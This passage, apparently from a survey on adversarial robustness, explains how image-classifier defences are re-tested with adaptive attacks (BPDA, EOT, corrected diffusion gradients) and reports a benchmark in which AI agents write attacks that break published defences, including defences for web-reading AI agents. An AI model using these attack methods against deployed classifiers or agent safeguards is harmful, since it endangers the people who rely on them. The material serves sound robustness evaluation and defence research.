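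Neither the true risk nor the obscurity can be computed directly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on both. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the complete defended model where they could, and elsewhere used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which needs no gradients. SPSA shifts every pixel value up or down at random, measures the loss after that shift and after the opposite one, and estimates the slope from the difference. It averages many estimates before each step. Because it compares points a small but finite distance apart, it can make progress where the gradient is zero or undefined.

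| Defence | Data and L-infinity limit | Accuracy with the original kind of test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | about 10% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% |
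| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | no material change |

The denoiser had won a public competition against more than 100 attacks whose designers had no access to it. In their own white-box test, the denoiser's designers used images built to fool the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues instead ran PGD, an existing attack, on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, and accuracy fell to zero. The obscurity was therefore 75 percentage points.

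Adversarial training held up against SPSA, which left 51% of the images correctly classified, more than PGD did. SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images. Before the experiments, Uesato and colleagues had predicted which defences would prove obscure, by asking whether the original test would have found any adversarial examples that existed. They were right about all five, but they had chosen these defences as illustrations, so the results do not show how common the problem was.

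### Four ways a good score can mislead

A high score can be misleading for four reasons, and each needs a different test.

| Problem | What has gone wrong | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed search | Harmful inputs exist inside the stated perturbation set, but the attack does not find them | An attack built for this defence, or a check that the attack can find a planted adversarial example |
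| Fit to the training attack | The model has learned to resist the inputs that one algorithm produces, and not the rest of the set | A different algorithm with the same perturbation set |
| Narrow perturbation set | The model is robust inside the set but fails outside it | Other kinds or sizes of change |
| Leakage | The test inputs influenced the training or design of the defence | New inputs, collected after the defence is final |

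In the first two cases, the harmful inputs lie inside the set that the defence claims to cover, but the causes differ. Failed search can affect a defence that was never trained on attacks, such as JPEG compression. Fit to the training attack arises because training changes the model until a previously effective attack stops working, as happened to the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with the fast gradient sign method. The two can occur together if a network learns to mask its gradients during training. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it is the strongest one known. That attack is probably no longer the strongest against a model tuned to resist it.

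The gap between a reported score and the accuracy that users would see under real attacks is the sum of three differences:

1. the score on the original test inputs minus the score of the same attacks on new inputs (leakage);
2. the score on new inputs minus the true robust accuracy over the stated set (failed search and fit to the training attack);
3. the robust accuracy over the stated set minus the robust accuracy over the changes that real attackers can make (a narrow perturbation set).

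An experiment that varies the inputs, the algorithm and the permitted changes at once can show that a score was too high, but not why.

Testers can check for a failed search in several ways without designing a new attack. Carlini and colleagues advise them to confirm that many small steps work better than one large step, that attacks succeed more often with a larger ε, and that a very large ε reduces accuracy to the level of random guessing. Attacks that use gradients should also do better than attacks that do not. If they do worse, the defence is probably masking its gradients. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) automates part of this work with six measurements taken while a gradient attack runs.

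These checks look for signs of trouble. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem that is known to have a solution:

1. Keep the defended network except for its last layer.
2. Around one test image, sample some altered images well inside the perturbation set and others exactly on its edge.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner images from the edge images without error. The original image counts as an inner one, so every edge image is now a permitted change that alters the label.
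4. Run the original attack on the modified network and see whether it finds such a change.

They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of the 13 published defences they examined, and stronger attacks had already broken nine of those 11. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a failed test to an error in a mathematical proof, which leaves the theorem unsupported but not necessarily false. Passing is weak evidence that a defence is robust, since an attack that finds planted examples may still miss the ones in the original network.

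### Selecting the best of many defences

Even if nobody fits a defence to its test on purpose, picking the highest score favours defences that the test overrates. Suppose that 20 defences all have a true robust accuracy of 50%, and that an attack suite overstates each one's accuracy by an independent random amount, spread evenly between 0 and 20 percentage points. The reported scores average about 60%. The largest of n such errors averages 20n/(n + 1) points, which is about 19 for n = 20. The top-scoring defence will appear about 69% robust, although it is no better than the others.

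A 21st defence that is truly 60% robust, and that the suite measures exactly, would come first only if all 20 others were overstated by less than 10 points. The probability of that is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The same arithmetic applies to one team that tries 20 versions of a defence and publishes the one that scores best.

If the winner is re-tested with a second suite whose errors have the same spread as the first suite's but are independent of them, the winner's score will average 60%. The nine-point drop is the effect of selection. The remaining ten-point overstatement is due to weak attacks, and the re-test does not reveal it. If the second suite resembles the first, its errors will be similar, and even the nine-point drop may not appear.

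The example depends on the errors varying between defences. A suite that overstated every defence's robustness by ten points would still rank them correctly. The results from Uesato and colleagues suggest that errors are unlikely to be so uniform, since obscurity ranged from about zero for adversarial training to 75 points for the denoiser.

### The trade-off between perturbation types

Searching a narrow perturbation set more thoroughly does not test a model against changes outside that set. Training can cover more kinds of change, but Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to all of them at once can be impossible.

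Their theorem concerns an artificial classification task. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

- One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ (at least one half) and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features comes from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

The features are independent given the label. With d = 10,000 and α = 3, η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 51% of the time. The sum of all the weak features has a mean of 300y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

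An L-infinity attacker who can move each feature by 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of the sum from 300 to −300, but can hardly affect x₀. An L1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can turn x₀ from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses x₀ therefore resists the L-infinity attacker and fails against the L1 attacker, while a classifier that uses the sum does the opposite.

The theorem states that no classifier does better by combining the features. For every classifier, the robust accuracies against L-infinity changes of size 2η and against L1 changes of size 2 add up to at most 100%. The accuracy against an attacker who may choose either type for each input is therefore at most 50%, the same as that of a classifier that always answers +1.

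The proof uses one change of each type. The first lowers every weak feature of an input labelled +1 by 2η, so that its strong feature is still typical of +1 but its weak features are typical of −1. The second reverses the strong feature of an input labelled −1, which produces the same combination. The two altered inputs have exactly the same distribution but different labels, so no answer can be right for both.

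Let p be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on such inputs. Let q be the same probability for the mirror-image case, with a strong feature typical of −1 and weak features typical of +1. Then

accuracy under the L-infinity change = ½(p + 1 − q),

accuracy under the L1 change = ½(q + 1 − p),

and the two sum to 1. Each is only one of the changes that the attacker may make, so by the upper-bound argument the worst-case accuracies can only be lower.

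A second theorem gives almost the same result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh point out that their distribution is much simpler than real data. The proof also requires the permitted changes to be large enough for the attacker to make the two classes match exactly.

### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

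Tramèr and Boneh tested whether real images show a similar trade-off by training some networks against one type of attack and others against several. The table gives results on 1,000 MNIST digits, with limits of 0.3 for L-infinity, 10 for L1 and 2 for L2. In the last column, a digit counts as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack.

| Attacks used in training | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
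|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| The strongest of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Without a trade-off, one network could match each specialist on its own type and reach up to 71.8% in the last column. The jointly trained network fell about 19 points short. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1, the specialists scored 71.0% and 66.2% on their own types. Joint training gave 61.1% against both, about five points below the 66.2% possible without a trade-off. The trade-off on photographs was therefore far milder than in the theorem. Part of it may come from the training method, since the joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data and lost their robustness only on new images.

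The MNIST results also include a clear case of an attack missing adversarial examples that exist. Against PGD with an L2 limit, the network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 78.1% and the network trained on L2 attacks scored 74.7%. Adding two more L2 attacks, one of which uses only the output labels, lowered the scores to 11.3% and 71.8% respectively, so PGD alone had ranked the wrong network first.

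Tramèr and Boneh traced this to the first layer of the L-infinity network, which had learned to ignore pixel values below 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0, so an L-infinity attacker limited to 0.3 cannot get them past the threshold. An L2 attacker can, by changing a few pixels a lot, but the gradient at 0 does not show which pixels to change. The jointly trained networks learned to do the same, and they resisted the gradient attacks used in training partly by masking gradients. This masking is a fit to the training attack, even though that attack was strong.

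Testing each type of change separately can still miss combinations. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation and shift with a smaller L-infinity change, the accuracy of their jointly trained networks fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing L-infinity and L1 changes on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. This fits another of their results, that a linear classifier that is robust to two norm-limited types of change is also robust to such mixtures of them.

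### Later work on the trade-off

Some later results are more encouraging. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1*, showed that a classifier robust to both L1 and L-infinity changes is also robust, to some degree, to every norm in between. With the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 12 for L1 and 8/255 for L-infinity, their formulas guarantee robustness within an L2 distance of about 0.22 for any classifier and about 0.61 for a linear one, compared with the usual L2 limit of 0.5. Linear classifiers do better because the inputs they assign to a class lie on one side of a flat boundary. If that side contains both perturbation sets, it also contains every weighted average of their points. Common deep networks are only piecewise linear, so for them 0.61 is a rule of thumb. This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because Croce and Hein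 assume robustness to both L1 and L-infinity changes, which the theorem rules out for its artificial task.

Training against the two extremes also works in practice. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, took a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity attacks and trained it for three more passes through the data, alternating between L1 and L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy against the worst of L1, L2 and L-infinity changes rose from 7.7% to 42.2%, while its accuracy against L-infinity changes alone fell from 48.1% to 44.3%. Most of the original weakness therefore came from not training on other norms, and only a small part from an unavoidable trade-off. All these accuracies were measured with attacks, so they are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy.

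Such training has not become universal. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that accuracy against the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than against L-infinity alone. The theory is also incomplete. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) analyses the trade-off for proven robustness and derives training methods that reduce it. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains against 18 attacks that change an image's meaningful properties as well as norm-limited ones, but lists a theory of such trade-offs as future work.

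### Guarantees without a known perturbation set

In practice, a defender may not be able to write down the set of changes that attackers will use. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021) show in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* that if a training algorithm has no description of this set and can only consult an attacker, its guarantees depend on that attacker.

- **A perfect attacker** either finds a harmful version of an input or correctly reports that none exists. Training with one can guarantee low error over the whole set.
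- **An imperfect attacker that never changes** can miss harmful inputs, as PGD can. Training with one can guarantee low error against future attacks by the same attacker, but not against any other.
- **An attacker that adapts** can defeat a model that stays fixed. If the defender sees each successful attack and updates the model, the total number of successes has a limit.

These guarantees require the family of possible models to have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes a worst-case sequence of examples can force on the best learning method. The algorithms in the proofs are also more complicated than ordinary adversarial training. Montasser and colleagues note that nobody had proved a comparable guarantee for adversarial training itself, even against future attacks from the same attack algorithm used in training.

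A fixed attack suite falls under the second case. Good performance against it can predict good performance against the same attacks on new inputs of the same kind. Any wider conclusion requires an assumption about how unseen attacks relate to the tested ones. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) studies the gap in robustness between the threat model used in training and unforeseen ones. On synthetic data, adding a penalty during training narrowed the gap but somewhat reduced accuracy when the changes to the inputs were small. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) considers defenders who retrain as new attacks appear. Simple retraining can make a model lose its robustness to the first attack, and the paper's theory supports penalising how far attacks can move the model's class scores.

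### When a narrow threat model is legitimate

A defender may object that failure outside the perturbation set should not count against a defence, because every defence must assume some limit on the attacker. Tramèr and Boneh reason similarly about the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which some researchers had accused of "overfitting" because it resisted L-infinity attacks but not L1 or L2 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh call the criticism somewhat unfair, since the network did what its designers had trained it to do and the trade-off may be unavoidable.

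A larger perturbation set is not always better. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that training an MNIST network to give the same answer for all changes within a norm limit can make it keep that answer even when a change turns one digit into another. An attack using such changes could reduce the true accuracy of some defences to that of random guessing. Neither high robust accuracy nor proofs of robustness protected the defences from this attack.

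The objection holds if the claim is as narrow as the threat model. An experiment that tests only L-infinity changes cannot support the much broader claim that a network is robust. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask designers who propose a general defence to also test it on rotations, shifts and common kinds of image damage.

A narrow claim still has to hold for every attack within its limits, so failed search, fit to the training attack and leakage can all make it false. A designer cannot solve this by limiting the threat model to the algorithms already tested, such as PGD with 20 steps. Almost any score would then be accurate by definition, but real attackers can just as easily use another algorithm. A useful limit specifies what attackers can do, such as how much of an image they can change or how many queries they can make, but not which method they use.

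## Re-tests of image defences with attacks built for each one

The designers of a defence usually choose both the threat model and the attacks that test it. In a re-test, other researchers replace the attacks but keep the same images and threat model, including the norm, the limit ε and the attacker's knowledge, because a success outside those limits would not refute the original claim. They take the published code, reproduce the reported score, work out how the defence works and build an adaptive attack, which is one designed against that defence. If the reported robust accuracy was 80% and the new attack leaves 30%, the first attacks missed adversarial examples for at least half of the test images.

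### How a defence can mask its gradients

The most common reason a re-test lowers a score is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless without removing the harmful inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can cause it.

Shattered gradients arise when some step in the defence has no derivative, or has one that is zero or wrong. Suppose that a classifier reads a single pixel value x between 0 and 1. The defence first rounds x to the nearest tenth, in the hope of wiping out small changes, and the classifier then computes

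s(x) = 0.55 − round(x),

and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. At x = 0.53 the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is 0.05, so the answer is "cat". The rounded value is 0.5 everywhere between 0.45 and 0.55, which makes the score flat there and its gradient exactly zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) moves in the direction of the gradient's sign, so it stays where it is. Yet an attacker with a limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, can raise x to 0.56. That rounds to 0.6, the score becomes −0.05 and the answer changes to "dog".

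(A random starting point would land above 0.55 about 18% of the time here. In a real image, thousands of values would have to cross their thresholds in helpful directions at once.)

Random gradients come from defences that make a random choice each time they process an image, such as how to resize it or which neurons to switch off. The attacker computes a gradient for one random choice, but the classifier makes a new choice when it processes the attacked image.

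Vanishing and exploding gradients come from defences that process an image in a long chain of steps. To get the gradient for the whole chain, the attacker multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, shrinking the gradient by 10% at each step multiplies it by about 0.00003, and enlarging it by 10% at each step multiplies it by almost 14,000. With the computer's rounding errors added, gradients this small or large are little use for choosing how to change the image.

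Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that results from a defence's design. A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training, as the jointly trained MNIST networks of Tramèr and Boneh did. According to *Auto-ART*, Li and colleagues found in 2025 that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some settings of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives to robustness.

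### Approximating a gradient and averaging over randomness

The standard remedy for a shattered gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network, which produces the output, and a backward pass, which calculates how the output would change with the input. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the step that shatters the gradient with a smooth function that behaves similarly.

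Many defences clean up an image with a function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. Since the cleaned image should look much like the original, g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at g(x).

In the rounding example, the derivative of 0.55 − z with respect to z is −1 everywhere, so an attacker following the approximate gradient raises x to lower the score. The first step of 0.015 takes x to 0.545, which still rounds to 0.5. The second takes it to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6 and changes the label.

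The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at every step, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack. It must also run the real defence on the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth substitute on both passes, the attack was many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the remedy for randomness. The attacker targets the average output over the defence's random choices r, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

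∇ₓ E[f_r(x)] = E[∇ₓ f_r(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f_rᵢ(x).

The number of samples, n, strongly affects how often the attack gets the sign of a slope right. Suppose the true slope for some pixel is +1, and a single random choice adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. One sample has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 10 samples 74%, and the average of 100 samples 98%. However, using n samples makes each step of the attack take n times as much computation.

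An attacker can handle a long chain of computations by applying BPDA to the whole chain, or by searching only over images that the chain would leave unchanged. With enough memory or time, the attacker can also compute the full gradient, which later became important for attacking defences that use diffusion models.

### The re-tests from 2017 to 2022

Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published the first large re-test, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, in 2017. It covered ten detectors, which try to recognise altered images and reject them, so an attack has to fool both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten by writing new loss functions for the attack to optimise. Hardly any defences at that time came with a test against adaptive attacks.

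A year later, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed robustness against white-box attackers. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

| Defence | Data | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy in the re-test |
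|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Input transformations (the strongest) | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The limit was an L-infinity change of about 8/255 for the first four rows and about 4/255 for cascade adversarial training, and a small L2 change for the input transformations. Only cascade adversarial training and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not mask their gradients. The latter kept an accuracy of 47%.

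Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, as does every other value between 0.6 and 0.7. The designers built a special attack that searched over these codes, and by also training on it they reached 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps between codes with ramps on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%, well below the 47% of ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. Adding the encoding made the network less robust because the attack used in training often failed, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

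The designers of random resizing and padding had dismissed an attack that averaged over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which Athalye and colleagues found it overfitted to. EOT, which averages in this way, brought accuracy to zero even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier got the image wrong ten times out of ten. The designers of stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off neurons, had tested it with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps brought its accuracy to zero as well.

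These failures prompted designers to change their tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues put the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then re-tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences, almost all of which the designers had already tested with adaptive attacks. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of a network without the defence. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

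Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the ones in the original papers. One frequent mistake in those papers was to reuse, unchanged, an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence. Others were to attack only part of the defence and to add so many terms to the loss that the attack could not optimise it.

A subtler mistake was to use an inconsistent loss, meaning one that can reach its best value without the attack succeeding. A recent example involves dummy-class defences, which give the network extra classes and translate an answer in a dummy class back to the real class it stands for. A standard attack is designed to raise the score of any other class above that of the correct one. The dummy class's score is the easiest to raise, so the attack raises it and stops, although the final answer is still right. More computation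 would not fix this, because the attack would still be optimising the wrong loss. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) identifies this flaw as the reason standard attacks make such defences look more robust than they are, and proposes an attack that takes the dummy classes into account.

One of the thirteen defences masked its gradients on purpose. It kept only the k largest outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image could then activate different neurons and make the network's output jump. For such functions, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying attacks that use only the network's scores or labels, which may work better than gradient-based attacks even when the attacker has full access to the network.

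In 2022, Francesco Croce and colleagues also re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation for every image they receive, adjusting either the image or the network before classifying it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-Time Defenses* reported that none was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed defence. Some were less robust than the network they were supposed to protect, even though they used more computation per image.

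### Warning signs and the 2019 checklist

A designer can detect many of these failures before a re-test. In the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding, for example, a black-box attack using adversarial images built on a different network lowered accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%. This was a warning sign, because a white-box attacker could have used the same images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 67%. Athalye and colleagues add that random guessing should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. They suggest checking this with 100,000 or more random points around an image.

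Carlini, Athalye and colleagues turned such lessons into a checklist in their 2019 guide. Besides a precise threat model and the checks on attack strength described earlier, it asks designers to:

- release the code and trained models, and report every setting of the attacks;
- double the number of attack steps and confirm that the success rate does not rise, which would mean that the attack had stopped too early;
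- fix a randomised defence to one random choice and confirm that attacks then succeed, before averaging over all choices;
- remove any step without a derivative and confirm that attacks succeed on what remains;
- build adversarial images on a substitute network as similar as possible to the defended one, and try those too;
- remove the defence's components one at a time to find out which of them matter.

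The checks on randomness and missing derivatives show why an attack failed. If an attack succeeds against one fixed random choice but fails against the full defence, either the randomness provides real protection or the attacker is averaging too few samples. Averaging more samples will usually show which. If the attack also fails with the randomness fixed, something other than the randomness is causing the failure.

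Nearly all of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test had already been through some kind of adaptive test, but they still failed. Evaluators can use a checklist to spot a weak attack, but they have to design a stronger one themselves.

### Diffusion purification

The longest dispute of this kind concerns diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators. They learn to turn noise into a natural-looking image by removing a little noise at a time. In 2022, Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean images before classification. It adds enough random noise to drown out an attacker's small changes, then removes the noise in dozens of steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. They argued that the output should be a natural image, whatever the attacker had done to the input.

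This design has two classic obstacles to gradient attacks, randomness and a long chain of steps. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the originally reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 70.64%, measured with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. That test used an approximate gradient because the full one would not fit in memory.

Successive re-tests found faults in the one before:

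1. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), replaced the chain with a shorter one to get a better gradient. PGD with averaging then succeeded more often than AutoAttack did.
2. Chen and colleagues computed the full gradient in 2023 by storing some intermediate images and recalculating the rest on the way back. *ADBM* (2024) objects that they used too few attack steps or too few random samples, and that Lee and Kim had still not used the full gradient.
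3. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that averaging is itself part of the problem. Different random cleanings can call for different changes to the image, and the average may suit none of them. Their attack concentrates on the cleanings that are easiest to exploit.
4. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier programs for computing the gradient, including the one behind *DiffHammer*.

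The errors were often small programming mistakes. In one common software library, rounding could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Other programs ignored one of the ways the input image affects the output. Researchers had also used few random samples because they processed them one at a time. Kassis and colleagues ran the samples in parallel and used up to 128 for each gradient on CIFAR-10. With correct gradients, AutoAttack did significantly better than the earlier attacks, and the special techniques in *DiffHammer* and a similar attack made results worse.

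Kassis and colleagues also challenge the reason for expecting the defence to work. The model that removes the noise is a neural network whose output depends on the image it receives. They prove that a gradient attack through the whole chain steers this network towards producing images that the classifier misclassifies, so the output need not be a natural image of the original class.

Their second complaint is that earlier studies cleaned each attacked image only once before recording whether the classifier got it right. An attacker who can resubmit an image gets a new random cleaning each time. If each cleaning independently has a 10% chance of failing, a single test gives an accuracy of 90%, but the image has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Kassis and colleagues call the single test statistically invalid. This is too strong as a criticism of the average over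 a test set, because errors on individual images cancel out and the average correctly estimates how often one submission succeeds. But the single test does leave out repeated submissions, which are realistic for spam and phishing.

Correcting the gradients and changing the scoring together lowered robust accuracy from 70.64% to below 17.19%. Not all of this drop came from better attacks, because the new scoring counted an image as broken if any one of several cleanings failed. A designer who had claimed robustness only against a single submission could fairly object to the scoring change. The gradient errors are harder to excuse, since correcting them also lowered accuracy when each image was cleaned only once.

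Classifying several cleaned copies of an image and taking a majority vote restored some robustness to norm-limited changes. Kassis and colleagues then reduced the vote's robust accuracy to about zero with an attack that makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this attack limits a measure of visual similarity, not the L-infinity norm. The attack therefore exposes a practical weakness but does not refute a claim of robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 8/255.

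Later results are mostly bad for purification. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard diffusion purifiers against the smooth attack, and both scored 0.0% on CIFAR-10. The paper's new purifier did substantially better, but the test used only 64 images in each of three trials. Nobody has published an independent re-test.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues show that an attacker may not need to know which purifier is in use. They built adversarial images against one diffusion purifier whose gradient is easy to compute, then tried them on eight others, including simple filters, JPEG compression and newer diffusion methods. The images fooled the system 80.4% of the time on average at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. The classifier was the same throughout, so the attacker had more information than in a fully black-box attack. Their survey of attacks also notes that BPDA with an identity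 function works on purifiers without derivatives but not on diffusion purifiers, so testing a diffusion purifier only with this attack would overstate its robustness.

Attack techniques from 2018 still work against simpler defences. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defence and 8.3% when the attacker used BPDA to attack through it. Athalye and colleagues had broken JPEG compression the same way in 2018. Adding random noise gave 39.6% accuracy at first and 12.1% under an attack that averaged over the noise.

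### Can AI agents build the attacks?

Re-tests are rare because they take expert time. Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test this claim. The benchmark gives an AI agent the code of a published defence, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images. The agent must alter the images within the limit, using any method and any amount of computation. A program then measures the defence's accuracy on the altered images, and the defence counts as broken if this is less than half its accuracy on the unaltered ones.

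To assemble the benchmark, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 211 distinct defences with public code. They got the code running for 46 papers, which yielded 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which its teachers rewrote to be short and readable.

In the first version, from March 2025, the best agent on real code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. Of the 51 defence implementations, it ran 31, made 22 differentiable, took one gradient step against 13 and extended that step to a full attack against 11. Many defences were written in awkward or outdated code, and no model broke any of the 16 that used an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. When a defence masked its gradients even though it was differentiable, the agent never found the remedy. Including a published attack on the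 defence in the agent's instructions did not help much.

The scores rose within months. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) published the latest results in July 2025.

| Agent | Exercise defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The gap between the columns suggests that agents had much more trouble with untidy research code than with the idea of an attack. The older model did almost as well as the newer one on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defences, so a benchmark made only of exercises would not have shown most of the progress.

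Tramèr and colleagues were right that one fixed attack program cannot handle every defence. But agents that read a defence's code and write a new attack for it had broken 37% of the real defences by mid-2025, so adaptive attacks do not always need a human expert. The models behind these agents are more than a year old, so 37% is best read as a minimum for current ones.

Even a perfect agent would probably not reach 100%, because some defences are partly robust. For example, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues would not count as broken, because it kept just over half of its ordinary accuracy under PGD. Nobody has reported how many of the 51 defences a human expert could break under the same rule, so the gap between agents and experts is unknown. The models may also have seen published breaks of some defences in training, but this is a minor concern for the early scores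 because agents failed to use such a paper when given one.

### How the choice of defences limits the conclusions

The re-tests support the conclusion that published robust accuracies were often far too high, but they do not measure what share of all defences fail. Athalye and colleagues covered nearly every white-box defence without a proof at one conference, so "seven of nine" is a fair count for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues reported all thirteen defences they selected, but these were not a random sample. They chose defences that each illustrated a different idea and left out those they expected to fail in the same way.

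Publication habits also bias which re-tests are reported. According to Carlini and colleagues, researchers generally do not consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to cover many defences that fail for the same reason. Researchers who try to break a defence and fail have even less to publish. On the other hand, most re-tested defences had passed peer review at selective conferences, and the many that nobody has examined may well be worse. By early 2025, later work had broken just over thirty peer-reviewed defences, while the benchmark's search had found 211 with public code.

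Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might improve robustness in another form. In each case, they refuted only a particular score for a particular implementation.

When a defence survives a re-test, the result is harder to interpret than when it fails, because survival depends on how good the new attack was. Defense-GAN, the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partly, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative network can produce. They found adversarial examples among the images the network can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The real version searched imperfectly and altered them, so the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images. The remaining 55% accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as was the figure it replaced.

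## Standard attack suites and leaderboards for image classifiers

An adaptive re-test requires an expert to study one defence at a time, and most defences are never re-tested this way. RobustML, an early website that collected robustness claims, relied on volunteers to test them, but Croce and colleagues say the volunteers did so too rarely. Readers therefore had to trust the designers' own tests. Designers chose both the attacks and their settings, such as the step size for projected gradient descent (PGD), and a poor choice of either raised the reported score.

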